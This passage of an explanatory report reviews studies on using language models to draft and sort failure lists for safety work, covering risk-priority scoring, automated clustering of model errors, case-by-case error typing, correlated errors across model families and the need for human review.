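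The model could also draw on 32 professional reports, including one on risk analysis. The physicists probably knew many of these reports, which may explain some of the overlap. The model gave nine of its ten modes a risk priority number above 125, and the tenth had a severity of 10. For each of the six shared modes, the model's number fell on the same side of 125 as the physicists' number. But because the model rated almost every mode as high-risk, its scores give little help in deciding which to address first.

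Studies outside medicine have also found models more useful for ideas than for judgement. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), product safety professionals assessed ChatGPT's analyses of six consumer products. ChatGPT did relatively well at brainstorming failure modes, but the professionals found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT analyse hazards in an automatic emergency brake and in a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be too unreliable without human intervention, but might outperform experts with careful design. Today's models are much stronger, so these findings may understate what models can now contribute.

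### Sorting failures that have already happened

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, automated both the search for failures and the sorting. One model writes test questions, and the software collects those that the model under study answers incorrectly. It then turns these failures into a list in four steps:

1. **Description:** GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error.
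2. **Embedding:** another model converts the question and the description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures get similar numbers. With the question alone, failures would tend to group by topic instead of by kind of error.
3. **Clustering:** an algorithm groups failures that lie close together and leaves isolated ones out.
4. **Summary:** a model describes what each group has in common. For larger groups, it sees a few typical failures from the centre and some from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the model under study got right.

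These near-miss successes help keep the description from becoming too broad. Suppose a group consists of wrong doses in discharge summaries. If the failures all involve decimal points and the near-miss successes all involve whole numbers, the description can be "misplaces the decimal point in a dose" instead of "gets doses wrong".

To test the groups, Huang and colleagues showed five annotators sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another. The annotators picked out the intruder 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also rated the descriptions 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. The intruder result is good evidence that the groups are coherent, though an intruder can also stand out because of its topic. The annotators did not sort the failures themselves, so there is no human list to compare with.

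The larger problem for a safety list is that clustering leaves many failures out. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the share, 32% to 51% of failures belonged to no group. Rare failures are the most likely to be left out, so someone would have to read the ungrouped ones.

The descriptions also mix failures with causes. In one group, the model under study designed a library database that stored authors' names in two places, although it was supposed to avoid such duplication. A reader can see the duplication in the design, but the description also includes a guess that the model had copied familiar templates. That guess is about the cause and would need to be removed. The method also relies on questions with one verified answer, whereas a discharge summary can be correct in many ways.

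Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, build their list case by case. They start with outputs that failed an automatic check. For each one, a model sees the request, the correct answer and the output, and explains the single most important problem. The model then takes the explanations one at a time, compares each with the list so far, and either adds one to the count of an existing type or writes a new type. Here is how this might work for discharge summaries:

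| Explanation | Decision | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy missing | New type | Missing allergy (1) |
| Latex allergy missing | Existing type | Missing allergy (2) |
| 5 g instead of 5 mg | New type | Missing allergy (2), wrong unit (1) |
| Scan appointment missing | New type | Missing allergy (2), wrong unit (1), missing appointment (1) |

If the model had called the first type "missing information", the appointment would have gone there too. The procedure never renames, merges or splits a type, so the level of detail can depend on which cases come first. A compiler would still have to consolidate the resulting types.

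Chirkova and colleagues tested both stages on 297 failed outputs that they had labelled themselves, drawn from 12 datasets. GPT-4o's explanations matched theirs in 66% of cases, ranging from 94% for converting pizza orders into structured data to 19% for answers to lifestyle questions. They used another model to judge whether the explanations matched. In a check of 50 cases, strong models' judgments had matched a person's 85 to 90% of the time.

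Some of the mismatches don't count against GPT-4o. In one lifestyle answer, the human label was that the text had hit a length limit, while GPT-4o labeled the answer incomplete. GPT-4o's label is better for a list of observable failures, because the length limit is the cause of the failure. Its tendency to oversimplify unusual problems is more worrying, because those are the problems a compiler most needs to know about. When a question was ambiguous and both answers were right, GPT-4o reported only that a required term was missing.

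Agreement on how to group the problems was much lower. On the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.14 on the real cases. It scored 0.73 on artificial cases, which were reworded versions of known problems and so easier to sort. The low score partly reflects errors in GPT-4o's explanations, and Chirkova and colleagues do not report how well two people would have agreed. Even so, it is low enough to treat such a list as a draft. Going case by case was still clearly better than sorting all the artificial cases in a single request, where GPT-4o's score fell from 1 with 100 cases to 0.05 with 1,000.

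Sorting real failures can reveal problems that people overlook when they only imagine what might go wrong. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a model label about 7,000 failures by 83 models and group the labels into 17 categories. The second most common was "missing required element", which they say researchers have rarely discussed. The categories are too broad to use unchanged on medical summaries, since "factual error" includes both inaccurate and invented information.

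### Copied lists and shared blind spots

A model may repeat failure lists from its training data. This can be a quick way to collect known failures, but a model does not independently confirm a failure by naming one that is already in the literature. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 problems that users reported with open-source models, relied on human labelling partly because new failures are often absent from models' training data.

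Repetition also makes it harder to check the list against held-back cases. Compilers can keep a published report from their panel, but the model may already have been trained on it. They need reports published after the model was trained, or unpublished incidents from their own hospital.

The model may also miss the same failures as the model that wrote the texts. The results from Huang and colleagues contain a hint of this. The table shows how many groups of failures they found in two models, depending on which model wrote the test questions:

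| Model under study | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Ministral 8B | 16 | 13 | 14 |

Huang and colleagues do not say which model wrote the questions for the first column, but it was probably GPT-5.2, which they used for their main experiments. If so, GPT-5.2 found only half as many groups in its own answers as the other two models found there, but it found more than they did in Ministral's answers. The numbers are small, so these differences could be due to chance.

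Using several models protects against relying on a poor one. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that hazard analyses by models from five vendors differed more than threefold in thoroughness. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models.

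Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why mixing companies may help so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family, which raises that share to 9.8%, and 0.26 for models from different families, which raises it to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would lower the share to 6.8%, a larger improvement than using models from different families.

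In their data, changing model families made even less difference (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them). Another method of reading the models' internal judgements gave a slight difference in the opposite direction. These were true-or-false judgements rather than lists of failures, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that accuracy matters more than who made the model when choosing a second one.

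Models may also produce similar lists because they favour the most typical answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that nobody collected human answers for comparison. Of the 750 responses they collected, 80.5% mentioned a river, but there were 37 different comparisons, 26 of which appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. Compilers looking for unusual failures should therefore probably ask a model for a long list, and then for failures missing from it, instead of asking for the most important one.

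Human review is still necessary, since 44 candidates in the radiotherapy study were rejected. But reviewers can only remove bad suggestions, so the list will miss any failure that neither the model nor the panel thought of. As with published reports, experts should write their own lists before they see the model's suggestions, and the compilers should note where each entry came from. They can then count how many held-back failures the human list covers with and without the model's additions.

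To find out whether a language model added more to a failure list than extra people would have, the developers of a taxonomy need a second human panel that works for as many hours as their staff spent working with the model. The experts who judge the new entries should not know which ones came from the model.
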